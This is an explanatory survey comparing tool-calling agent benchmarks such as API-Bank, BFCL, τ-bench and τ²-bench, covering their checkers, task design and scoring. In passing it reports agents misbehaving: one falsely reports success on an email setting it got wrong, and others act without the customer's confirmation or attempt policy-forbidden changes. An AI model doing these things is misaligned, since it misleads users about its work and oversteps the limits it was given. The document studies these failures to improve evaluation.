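# Tool-calling agent benchmarks compared: how answers are checked, how many steps tasks need, and how real the tools are

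## What a tool-calling benchmark consists of

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot look up a flight or cancel an order on its own. Tool calling lets it do such things. Developers describe software functions to the model, the model writes a request to run one, and an ordinary program runs the function and passes the result back. People usually call a model that works this way an agent. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes chatbots, which only reply to prompts, from agents, which act on an environment and get feedback from it. A tool-calling benchmark is a set of test tasks for such agents. Its score is normally the share of tasks the agent completes, and developers use it to compare models and decide which to deploy.

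### Tool calls and the loop around them

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a small imitation of an online shop, and its tools make a good first example. (The name is short for "tool-agent-user".) One tool lets the agent exchange items in an order that the customer has already received. Before the agent does anything, it gets a tool schema: the description of the tool that the model reads, with its name, its purpose, its arguments and their types. With the layout simplified and the descriptions reworded, the schema of the exchange tool looks like this:

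```
{
  "name": "exchange_delivered_order_items",
  "description": "Swap received items for other versions of the same
                  product. Get the customer's yes first.",
  "parameters": {
    "order_id":          "string; begins with a # sign",
    "item_ids":          "list of strings; what goes back",
    "new_item_ids":      "list of strings; replacements, in matching order",
    "payment_method_id": "string; covers or receives any price difference"
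  }
}
```

A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In one of the runs that Yao and colleagues published, a customer wants to swap a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the model writes:

```
{
  "name": "exchange_delivered_order_items",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "#W2378156",
    "payment_method_id": "credit_card_9513926",
    "item_ids": ["1151293680"],
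    "new_item_ids": ["7706410293"]
  }
}
```

The model itself runs nothing. The shop's code takes the call and checks that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that the replacement is in stock and is the same kind of product, and that the payment method belongs to the customer. Then it changes the order and returns the new record. Cut down to the parts that matter, the response is:

```
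{
  "order_id": "#W2378156",
  "status": "exchange requested",
  "exchange_new_items": ["7706410293"],
  "exchange_price_difference": -3.17
}
```

So the customer gets $3.17 back. If one of the checks had failed, the response would have been a line of error text, and the model would have had to work out how to handle it.

A program called the harness runs the model in a loop. At each step, it sends the model the tool schemas, the instructions and the record of everything so far, and the model outputs either a tool call or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the response to the record and calls the model again. After a message, it waits for the user's reply. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision process with two kinds of action, A = {tool_call, response}. A tool call changes the state of the environment and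 returns an observation, while a message to the user returns the user's next message. The state (here, the shop's database) is hidden from both the agent and the user, which is why so many tool calls are look-ups. The loop stops when the user ends the conversation or the harness reaches a cap, which in τ-bench is 30 agent actions, counting both calls and messages.

Harnesses differ in how many calls the agent can make at once. Under the rules of the τ-bench shop, the agent can make only one call at a time and can't send a message with it. In the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, the agent can issue an ordered group of calls as a single decision, as *LEAP* (2026) describes.

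### Steps, turns and trajectories

A step is one tool call and its response. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and may contain many steps or none. The trajectory is the full record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool responses, in order.

The number of steps and the number of turns can vary separately. Suppose the customer with the keyboard sends one message with their name, zip code, order number, the version they want, and permission to go ahead. The agent then takes four steps in one turn: it finds the customer's account, opens the order, looks up the available keyboards, and makes the exchange.

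In the published run, the same four steps took five turns. The customer said hello, and the agent asked for an email address (no steps). The customer gave a name and zip code instead, and the agent looked up the account (one step). The customer described the keyboard, and the agent opened the order and then the product list (two steps). The customer picked a version, and the agent asked for confirmation (no steps). The customer said yes, and the agent made the exchange (one step).

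Papers do not use "turn" consistently. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes one or several calls per turn, which fits the definition above. Yao and colleagues count each action by the agent as a turn, so a single tool call is a turn, and Prabhakar and colleagues number the agent's actions in the same way. Turn counts from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

### Task, starting state, tools and checker

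Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) define the parts of a benchmark in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. Each task has a user request q, a starting state s₀, a set of available tools A and an expected outcome o*. When an agent attempts the task, it produces a trajectory τ (unrelated to τ-bench). An evaluator E then turns the trajectory into a verdict, y = E(τ), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The evaluator, also called the checker, can be a program or another language model with grading instructions.

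The keyboard task has all of these parts. The request is a script for a second language model, which plays a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard and a smart thermostat. The agent never sees this script. The starting state is a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, in which the customer's order has already arrived. The tools are fifteen functions, seven of which can change the database. The expected outcome is defined by a single exchange call, written by the annotators, that covers both items. The checker compares the database after the agent's run with the database this call would produce.

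The starting state matters because the same call can be right in one state and wrong in another. The exchange function rejects any order whose status is not "delivered", and a successful exchange changes that status to "exchange requested". A second agent that started from the database the first one left would get an error on a correct call. Harnesses therefore restore the starting state before every run. Li and colleagues likewise restore the default values in API-Bank's databases.

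The choice of tools also affects what a task tests. Most of the shop's fifteen functions don't help with exchanging a keyboard. With these distractor tools present, the agent has to pick the right function as well as fill in its arguments.

The score depends on the checker more than on any other part. A checker needs a ground truth to compare each run against, which may be a list of annotated calls, an end state or a set of facts that the answer must contain. Vaghasiya and colleagues require that E(τ) = H(τ), where E is the checker's verdict on trajectory τ and H is the verdict of an expert who reads the whole trajectory. When the two differ, the checker has either passed a wrong run (a false pass) or failed a right one (a false fail).

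### The Model Context Protocol

A benchmark's tools can take a lot of work to write. Senior engineers spent 98 person-days writing 73 tools for API-Bank. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced, removes much of this work. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to models through the protocol. Any harness that supports MCP can request a server's list of tools, get their schemas in machine-readable form and call them in the same way, whether the server offers a weather service, a code repository or a calculator. Public registries list thousands of these servers. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) collected about 2,800 and kept 495, after dropping those that could not be reached remotely, required credentials or had faulty tools. *MCP-Flow* (2025), a dataset paper, says research has shifted towards MCP because tools such as older web interfaces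 are often unstable and follow no common standard. MCP only standardises the connection, so the service behind a server can still go offline or start returning different results.

### Test sets and training sets

Five datasets come up often in this field, but only some are benchmarks. API-Bank, from Alibaba and several partners including Peking University, tests models on hand-annotated dialogues with tools that actually run. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a training corpus in which language models play the user, the assistant and the tools, with a small test set added. τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests agents in customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. APIGen-MT, made at Salesforce AI Research in 2025, is a training set of conversations built on τ-bench's tools. Toucan, made in 2025 at the University of Washington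 and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, is a training set of trajectories recorded on real MCP servers.

| Dataset | Makers | For training | For testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API-Bank | Li and colleagues | 1,888 dialogues | 314 dialogues |
| ToolAlpaca | Tang and colleagues | 3,938 instances | 214 instances |
| τ-bench | Yao and colleagues | none | 165 tasks |
| APIGen-MT | Prabhakar and colleagues | 5,000 trajectories | none |
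| Toucan | Xu and colleagues | about 1.5 million trajectories | none |

A test set measures a model, so its tasks must be kept out of the model's training data. A training set is used to change a model, most simply by giving it trajectories to imitate. The training sets in the table can be much larger than the test sets because one bad example among 1.5 million does little harm, while one bad task among 165 distorts every tested model's score. Test sets are small partly because people check them by hand. Each API-Bank test dialogue cost about $8 to annotate, compared with $0.10 for a machine-generated training dialogue.

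Surveys and comparison tables nevertheless list the two kinds together. *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey, lists ToolAlpaca's corpus under tool-use benchmarks, and so do Li and colleagues in their comparison. *Live API-Bench* (2025) counts the 60,000 entries of APIGen, the predecessor of APIGen-MT, among existing benchmarks. This is partly because some papers release both kinds at once, as Li and colleagues did.

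The better reason is that training sets and benchmarks need the same parts. Prabhakar and colleagues also start from a task, a database, a set of tools and a ground truth, and they also run a checker on each trajectory. They keep only the trajectories that pass, while a benchmark keeps all the verdicts and reports the share of passes. The overlap is larger still in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the checker's verdict is the reward. It therefore makes sense to compare the designs of all five datasets, but not to compare their sizes as if they were exams of different lengths.

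### Three design questions

Three questions separate these datasets from one another. Can a checker establish whether the result is right? Does the task need several actions that depend on each other? Are the tools real services or imitations? Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, use nearly the same criteria to compare API-Bank, ToolAlpaca, APIGen-MT, Toucan and a successor of τ-bench. They conclude that no existing dataset manages to be verifiable, realistic and scalable at once. (Scale takes the place of dependent actions in that verdict.)

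"Real" is the least clearly defined of these criteria. *MCP-Flow* classifies τ-bench as having real-world tools, although they are Python functions that work on invented customers and orders. The functions behave consistently and change a database, but they aren't connected to an actual shop.

The three aims also conflict with each other. Real tools, for example, can make results harder to check, because if a task asks for a share price or tomorrow's weather, the annotated answer goes out of date almost immediately. Li and colleagues had this problem with their search tools, and solved it by recording the results at one moment and building them into the tool. The answers stay correct, but the tool is no longer live. *Live API-Bench* makes a similar trade-off. Its tools query real-world data in databases that researchers can host themselves, so the tools are "live" in the sense that they run,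 but the answers stay fixed.

Longer tasks are also harder to check because there are more correct ways to complete them. In the τ-bench shop, an agent can identify a customer by email address or by name and zip code, and it can read the customer's profile before opening the order or skip the profile. Three independent look-ups can be made in six different orders, and harmless extra calls add further variation. A checker that compares the run with one fixed list of calls will fail an agent that took a different correct route. Vaghasiya and colleagues call this fault "trajectory lock-in".

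Yao and colleagues avoid this by checking the final state of the database and ignoring the steps the agent took to reach it. This pushed them towards imitation tools, because they need a database that they can reset, read in full and compare field by field, which the operator of a real shop is unlikely to offer. They also had to rewrite each customer's script until only one end state was possible.

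A benchmark can keep its correct answers from changing by replaying recorded tool responses instead of calling live tools. Lu and colleagues do this with recorded calls to real MCP servers. An agent that makes a call unlike any in the recordings gets an error, on the grounds that the known solution did not need that call. However, an agent with a different but valid solution may get the same error.

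## Checking tool calls against an annotated answer

The oldest way to check a tool call is to compare it with a correct call written in advance. An annotator writes this call after reading the user's request and the tool schemas, and a program compares the model's call with it. The hard part is deciding when two calls count as the same. The program can run both and compare their effects, or compare only their form, which takes less work but is stricter.

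### API-Bank

API-Bank (Li et al., 2023) compares the effects of a model's tool calls with those of the annotated calls. The models in its results are long out of date, but later benchmarks have required most of the same design choices.

They began by interviewing more than 500 people who wanted to connect tools to a language model. Some of these people needed two or three tools, and others needed hundreds, which was too many to describe in the model's input. Some were happy to split a job into small requests, while others wanted to state the whole job once. Li and colleagues turned these needs into three levels:

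- Call (214 dialogues): the model sees the schemas of the tools and has to write the right call.
- Retrieve+Call (50 dialogues): the model sees only a search tool. It has to reduce the user's request to a few keywords, find a suitable tool and call it. Each request needs one tool.
- Plan+Retrieve+Call (50 dialogues): the model again has only the search tool, but the user states a complex request in one go and the model has to work out the chain of calls.

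The search tool turns the keywords and every tool's description into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and returns the one tool whose embedding is closest to the keywords' embedding. If the keywords are badly chosen, the model may never see the tool it needs.

Computer science students wrote the dialogues. Two of them discussed each annotation, and two more checked its format and logic. They wrote 400 dialogues and threw out 21.5%, which left 314 dialogues containing 753 calls in total.

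The model's call counts as correct if it makes the same database query or change as the annotated call and returns the same result, which is why the search results had to stay frozen. The wording can differ from the annotation if the difference has no effect on the tool, but free text has to match. In one published dialogue, the model adds a reminder with the content "sales report". If it had written "sales report meeting", the database would hold a different entry and the call would fail.

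These are the shares of correct results, in percent:

| Model | Call | Retrieve+Call | Plan+Retrieve+Call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 63.7 | 37.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59.4 | 38.5 | 22.0 |
| Lynx-7B | 49.9 | 30.4 | 20.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 24.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 23.6 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 scored higher on the hardest level than on the easiest. Li and colleagues suggest that this reflects its strength in reasoning and planning, which may well explain its large lead over GPT-3.5 on the hardest level. But the scores don't show that GPT-4 found planning easier than writing a single call. The percentages fit counts of 399 calls on the first level, 135 calls on the second and 50 whole dialogues on the third, so the levels probably weren't scored in the same unit. If GPT-4 passed 35 of 50 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval runs from about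 56% to 81%, which includes its score on the easiest level. The published prompt for the hardest level also contains a worked example, unlike the one for the easiest level.

Li and colleagues also sorted GPT-4's errors. In 68% of them, GPT-4 failed to find the right tool through the search. In 18%, the evaluation system could not parse its output, partly because GPT-4 sometimes issued several calls at once, which the prompt prohibited. These percentages would fit a sample of only 28 errors. A user might not mind getting three look-ups at once, and some tasks in later benchmarks require it. Some of the errors are therefore failures to follow a format instruction, and are weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could have done the task.

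"API hallucination" makes up 61% of Lynx's errors. The label covers any call whose tool name differs from the annotated one, so a call to a real tool that the annotators did not choose counts even if the model did not invent the tool. Some of Lynx's calls did name tools that the prompt never offered.

Lynx is Alpaca after training on API-Bank's training set, which Li and colleagues produced with ChatGPT. When they put all their requirements into one prompt, only 5% of the resulting data was usable. They then split the work into five prompts. The first four generated a domain, its tools, a user request, and the calls with simulated responses, and the fifth checked the result. This check removed 35% of the dialogues, and annotators found 94 of 100 sampled from the rest usable. Training on this set doubled Alpaca's accuracy on the first level. In a separate comparison on that level, Alpaca trained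 on ToolAlpaca's corpus reached 53.9% and Lynx reached 54.6%. Li and colleagues took this as evidence of better data, since Lynx used 6,184 training samples and the ToolAlpaca corpus had 10,366, but a gap of less than one point is too small to rank the two sets.

#### Scoring replies with ROUGE-L

After a call, the agent still has to tell the user what happened. Li and colleagues score this reply with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that researchers first used for automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the annotated reply and the model's reply, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the annotated reply m words and the model's reply n words, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and the usual way of combining them gives

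F = 2L / (m + n).

Suppose the annotated reply is "Your alarm for 7 am has been deleted", which has eight words. The reply "Your alarm for 8 am has been deleted" shares seven of them in order and scores 14/16, or 0.88, even though the time is wrong. The reply "Done, I removed the 7 am alarm" is right but shares only "7 am" in order, so it scores 4/15, or 0.27.

The published scores are another reason for doubt. On the Call level, GPT-4 got the most calls right, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.37, below GPT-3.5's 0.46 and even Lynx's 0.43. GPT-4 may simply have worded its replies less like the annotators' replies.

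### Syntax-tree matching in the Berkeley leaderboard

A benchmark that runs every call can only include tools that someone has built, which in API-Bank's case meant 73. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the structure of a call without running the tool, so that the check would work for thousands of functions. According to Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, the leaderboard began because the Berkeley team could not find an open model in 2022 that handled function calls reliably, so it trained its own models and then needed to measure how good they were.

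An abstract syntax tree is the structure that a parser extracts from a line of code. For a tool call, the tree has the function's name at the top and the arguments and their values below. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Switchcraft* that the checker compares the function name, argument names, types and values with those of the annotated call. The answer key can hold several acceptable values for one argument, so "Illinois" and "IL" can both pass if the annotators thought to include both.

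Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, an adaptation of the benchmark for another testing framework, includes a complete question that makes a good example. A player has a die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only tool is `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes a number of trials n, a number of successes k and a probability of success p. The annotated call has n=20, k=5 and p=0.6. Here is how syntax-tree matching would treat three possible answers:

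| Arguments in the model's call | Difference from the annotated call | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k=5, n=20, p=0.6 | only the order of the named arguments | pass |
| n=20, k=6, p=0.6 | the model took the face of the die for the number of successes | fail |
| n=20, k=15, p=0.4 | the model counted the 15 rolls that are not sixes | fail |

The third call is correct, because five sixes in 20 rolls means 15 other results, and both calls return about 0.0013. The question comes from a group of early BFCL tasks in which the checker ran the calls and compared the results. The third call would pass that check, rounding aside, but the current version of BFCL has no such group. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) lists both this execution check and the syntax-tree check among BFCL's metrics at the time.

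Few models will reverse the question like that. Among real rejections, Agarwal and colleagues found equivalent calls that were more ordinary. In one, GPT-5.3-chat searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and the annotated call listed them in the opposite order. In another, the model left out a page number of 0, the schema's default. They found few such rejections on BFCL's own questions but very many when they used the checker on other datasets. BFCL's answer keys can also be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped five BFCL tasks whose keys conflicted with the rules for default arguments.

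Descriptions of the checker differ on how it compares strings. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it ignores only differences in letter case. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) states that it also strips punctuation. Either way, "15 June" does not match "15th June" unless the answer key lists both.

### BFCL's versions

The maintainers' page for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists four versions. Each new version kept most of the older questions and added a new kind.

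Version 1 consists of single requests. In the "simple" group, the model gets one tool and makes one call. In "multiple", it gets several tools and must choose one. In "parallel", it must make several calls, such as working out the sales tax on purchases in three cities. A fourth group combines the last two. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that no call in these groups depends on another's output. *Hammer* (2024) counted over 1,700 questions, with most types written for Python and some for Java, JavaScript and web interfaces.

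Version 1 also has questions that none of the offered tools can answer, where the right response is to make no call. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model asked about traffic laws in Texas made the understandable mistake of calling a tool for searching lawsuits. But a model can also pass these questions without understanding them. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports that three small models, including Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0% on every group of questions that requires a call and 100% on this one.

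Version 2 added functions and questions contributed by users. *STAR* (2026) explains that these "live" questions were meant to reduce contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in its training data. The name is misleading, because Agarwal and colleagues score these questions by syntax tree, like the older ones, and that requires no service. *Notation Matters* (2026) nonetheless leaves the live groups out on the grounds that they rely on public services whose responses change.

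Version 3 added conversations of several turns in simulated systems, such as a file system or a stock-trading account. Besides the base group, one group withholds a function the agent needs, one leaves out a piece of information, and one fills the context with extra material. The checker runs the calls because syntax-tree matching would work poorly when an agent explores first or recovers from an error. At the end of each turn, it compares the state of the simulated system with the state that the annotated calls produce, as EvalScope's *BFCL v3* describes. Some requests only read data without changing the state, so a second check looks at the tool responses. Everything the annotated calls return must appear among the responses the agent received, but extra responses are allowed.

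Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on individual turns from these conversations. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of the turns that ended correctly included at least one failed call that the model then recovered from. A checker that required a perfect list of calls would have marked those turns wrong.

Version 4, which Gorilla announced in July 2025, is still the current one. It added web search, memory and a test of how sensitive a model is to the format of its prompt. In the memory tasks, the agent has to store information and find it again later, using one of three kinds of storage. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists 22 groups of tasks and gives the formula for the overall score:

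Overall = 0.4 × Agentic + 0.3 × Multi-turn + 0.1 × Live + 0.1 × Non-live + 0.1 × Hallucination

"Agentic" is the average of web search and memory, and "Hallucination" covers the questions where the agent should make no call. In EvalScope's sample run, which used only ten questions per group, the model qwen-plus scored 85% on both live and non-live calls, 95% on hallucination, 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and 35.8% on agentic ones. The formula combines these into an overall score of 52.1%.

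Single-turn call matching, the method BFCL first became known for, now accounts for only a fifth of the overall score. Overall scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. Even two V4 scores may not be, because the maintainers' software counts any group that a researcher did not run as zero. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) leaves out web search, which would cap the overall score at 80%, so it divides the weighted sum of the remaining scores by 0.8. The result is a reasonable measure, but it is on a different scale from the official score.

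### Current scores

By 2026, single-turn calls had become fairly easy, even for small models. *ProCredit* (2026) reports 85.7% on non-live single-turn calls for a model with 4 billion parameters and 87.2% for one with 9 billion. GPT-5.3-chat, a much more expensive model, scored 84.1% in Agarwal and colleagues' run, which also included the live questions. Because the question sets differ, these scores can't show which model is better, but they suggest that this part of BFCL no longer separates strong models from weak ones very well. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also notes that a model can score near the maximum on non-live calls and still fail multi-turn tasks.

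Multi-turn scores are lower and vary more. Both small models in *ProCredit* scored about 52%. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 passed 25 of 50 base conversations under the official checker, which they show to be wrong in a fair number of cases. GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Agarwal and colleagues' test, but that test was easier because it scored single turns, each starting from a correct history, rather than whole conversations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL*, which records how dozens of models did on 4,133 of the questions, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

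*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) shows why it is useful to look at the groups separately, since averaging would hide most of the differences in its results. Its small base model scored 95.5% on simple Python calls and 21.9% on multi-turn tasks. After training on cleaned-up examples, its multi-turn score rose to 26.6%, but its score on recognising questions that no tool could answer fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on the non-live set. The model had apparently become more likely to call tools, which helps on multi-turn tasks but causes errors when no tool fits the question.

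### What a matching call shows

Matching shows whether a model can write a call in the right format, pick the right tool and fill in the arguments. It also takes little compute and gives the same result every time, which *Notation Matters* counts as an advantage over using a language model as judge. Matching also catches errors that matter a lot in practice. In one BFCL conversation, the user wants to buy 150 shares, and one wrong argument would sell them instead.

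The errors are also easy to sort by type. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity* does this for questions that need several calls to different tools. A model trained on the ToolACE dataset made the wrong number of calls on 36% of them, compared with 5.5% for a model trained on the APIGen dataset. Developers can see from this what to fix, which they couldn't from a pass rate alone.

The software around a model may partly explain its apparent skill with formats, though. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two ways to run BFCL. In one, the evaluation code puts the tool descriptions into the prompt as plain text and parses the model's raw output. In the other, the server that runs the model handles both steps. If the parser doesn't fit the model, good calls can be lost before they reach the checker.

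The more serious weakness is trajectory lock-in, meaning that the answer key contains only the route its annotators had in mind. A simple request with one suitable tool often has only one sensible call, and annotators can list the different ways to spell its arguments. Longer tasks have too many valid routes to list, so some later benchmarks accept any valid route.

In an example that Li and colleagues give for API-Bank's hardest level, the user asks for a financial analyst's monthly salary after taxes. The model finds a salary tool, which returns 100,000, then a tax tool, which returns 70,000, and replies that the monthly salary is $70,000. The first figure is almost certainly a yearly salary, so the right answer would be around $5,800 a month. A checker that used these calls as its ground truth would pass them even though the reply is wrong. It would fail an agent that correctly divided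 the salary by twelve before working out the tax, because that agent would send the tax tool a different number.

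## Checking the final state of a database or application

A benchmark can check only the final state of each run, by comparing the database after the agent finishes with the state that a correct run would leave behind. It then doesn't need a list of valid ways to complete the task. The agent can look things up in any order, recover from a failed call or ask the customer extra questions without changing the verdict.

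Reading the database also protects against false reports of success. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, includes a case where a user wants to turn off the automatic reply on their email account. The agent makes the call, gets no error and reports success, quoting the new value and the time of the update. But the agent has set the value to a piece of text instead of true or false, and the system treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stays on. Neither the user nor a checker that read only the agent's messages would notice the error.

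After a correct run, the requested records exist with the right values and nothing else has changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) calls the first requirement the postcondition and the second the frame condition, both terms from program specification. Most final-state checks handle the postcondition well, but they differ a lot in how much of the frame condition they cover.

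### The parts of τ-bench

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. Each has databases in JSON (a plain-text data format), Python functions that serve as tools, a written policy for the agent to follow, and a set of tasks.

| | Retail | Airline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database contents | 1,000 orders, 500 users and 50 products | 2,000 reservations, 500 users and 300 flights |
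| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. The simulated customer can word things differently from run to run, but has no tools and can't access the database directly.

The tool code enforces some of the policy's rules, such as the one on payment methods, but the agent has to apply others itself. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to the flights in a basic economy booking, but the tool that changes flights doesn't check the fare class. If the agent ignores the rule, the tool responds normally and the final database differs from the ground truth. Comparing the databases can therefore test whether the agent followed the policy without referring to the policy itself. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its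 success rate fell by 22 percentage points on the airline tasks but only 4 on the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense.

A task consists of the customer's script, the calls that should change the database, and sometimes a list of facts that the agent must tell the customer. The annotators don't have to list look-ups for the check, because look-ups don't change the database.

### How the reward works

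In one of the published tasks, a customer called Mei Davis has received a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for their cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know the saving either way.

The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04 back, while the exchange would save her $41.64. The right outcome is therefore to return the bottle and leave the other items alone. With the fields rearranged, the ground truth is:

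```
{
  "outputs": ["54.04", "41.64"],
  "actions": [{
    "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
    "arguments": {
      "payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405",
      "item_ids": ["2366567022"],
      "order_id": "#W2890441"
    }
  }]
}
```

The reward for a run is

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the annotated call produces. In that database, the order has the status "return requested" and everything unrelated to the return is as it was at the start. The other factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every required string, here "54.04" and "41.64". Because the reward is a product, a run gets no credit for doing only half of this.

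If the agent also tries to exchange the pet bed, the result depends on which call it makes first. If it exchanges the bed first, the order's status changes to "exchange requested" and the record includes the swap. None of the shop's tools can undo an exchange, so r_action will be 0 whatever the agent does next. If it returns the bottle first, the order no longer has the status "delivered", so the exchange function returns an error and changes nothing. The run can then still pass, even though the agent tried to do something the policy forbids.

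| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns the bottle and gives both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but gives only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanges the pet bed and gives both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle, gives both amounts, then tries the exchange and gets an error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle without asking for confirmation and gives both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

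The string check is crude. It would fail an agent that told Mei Davis she would get "about $54" back, but it would accept $154.04 as the refund amount, because "154.04" contains the correct figure, "54.04". Still, it is more reliable than the word-overlap score that Li and colleagues used for API-Bank's replies, because it checks only for the facts the customer asked about.

A program can produce the expected database by running the annotated calls on a fresh copy of the starting database. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an agent benchmark whose checker does this by resetting the database, replaying the reference solution and computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. Because of a bug, the checker didn't restore the agent's database afterwards. If a researcher rescored a run that had failed only on the database check, the checker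 compared the reference solution with itself and the check passed.

### Why every task needs a single correct outcome

Comparing databases like this only works if each task has exactly one correct final database. If a script didn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. An agent that handled both conversations perfectly would then pass one and fail the other.

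To remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues drafted a script, ran a GPT-4-turbo agent on it, read the trajectory and tightened the script, repeating this until they were sure that only one outcome was possible. They also ran each retail task at least 40 times and inspected every task that the agent rarely or never completed. Even then, they traced four of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs they examined to typos or ambiguities in the scripts, which they fixed.

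The resulting scripts cover contingencies that few real customers would think of. The customer with the mechanical keyboard wants one with clicky switches, a full-size layout and RGB lighting, but will accept no backlight if that combination is unavailable. In an airline script from the benchmark's successor, a customer wants to add a second passenger to a booking, but will drop that passenger if the price is above $500, and will pay only with a single travel certificate. Without these details, an agent could reasonably make any of several different bookings.

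The tools also help keep the outcome unique. The exchange function sorts the item numbers before saving them, so two agents that list the same items in different orders leave identical databases. A customer can give only two reasons for cancelling an order, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake", which avoids API-Bank's problem with free text. The airline's policy also fixes the current date and time, because some bookings are refundable only within 24 hours.

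Checking for a single correct outcome doesn't work for many ordinary tasks. A request such as "find my sister a birthday present for under $50" has many good outcomes, and a checker that accepts only one of them would fail most good agents. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge a possible bias, because they tuned the scripts while watching one agent.

### What the final state leaves out

Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a successful run but isn't sufficient. Their example is an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The policy requires a "yes" before any change to the database, but the "yes" appears only in the conversation, not in the order record.

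Other rules have the same problem. The agent must verify the customer's identity at the start, must not help with another customer's orders and must not give subjective recommendations. An agent could open another customer's order and reveal the address without changing the database. For a real shop, this might be a worse failure than exchanging the wrong keyboard.

### The four kinds of assertion in τ²-bench

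Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-bench*, extended the benchmark and split its check into separate parts. An assertion is a condition that must hold for the run to pass, and τ²-bench has four kinds:

- Environment assertions cover the final state, either by comparing databases as before or by testing one specific condition, such as whether a phone has service.
- Communication assertions cover the information that the agent had to give the user, and work like the string check in τ-bench.
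- Natural-language assertions are plain English statements about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of a problem. They need a language model as judge.
- Action assertions require particular calls to appear somewhere in the trajectory.

Each task can use any combination of these. Action assertions can catch a missing step that leaves no trace in the database, but they will also fail an agent that solves the problem with a different call, which final-state checks avoid.

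Barres and colleagues also added a telecom company, where the simulated customer has tools for operating a phone. In one task, the customer has no service because his phone is in airplane mode and the SIM card has come loose. The agent can't fix either problem itself, so it has to get him to turn off airplane mode and reseat the card. The task lists both actions as its solution, but the checker only tests whether the phone's service status is "connected".

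This check doesn't require a unique final state. John Smith could turn off his mobile data along the way and the run would probably still pass, because the assertion covers only the service status. The check therefore allows more routes than a full comparison would, but also more side effects. Barres and colleagues do make sure that the telecom tasks require some work. A program applies each task's solution and confirms that the problem persists until every part is in place, and that all the assertions then hold.

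Having several kinds of assertion makes it easier for two versions of the benchmark to end up scoring tasks differently. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that no task in the official version counts natural-language assertions towards its reward. In Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, an adaptation of the benchmark, a grading model checks these assertions in the airline tasks, and an agent must meet them to pass. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks in that version and 62.5% on the official leaderboard. The two scores don't measure quite the same thing, though the gap could easily be chance, since the first has a standard error of about 7 points.

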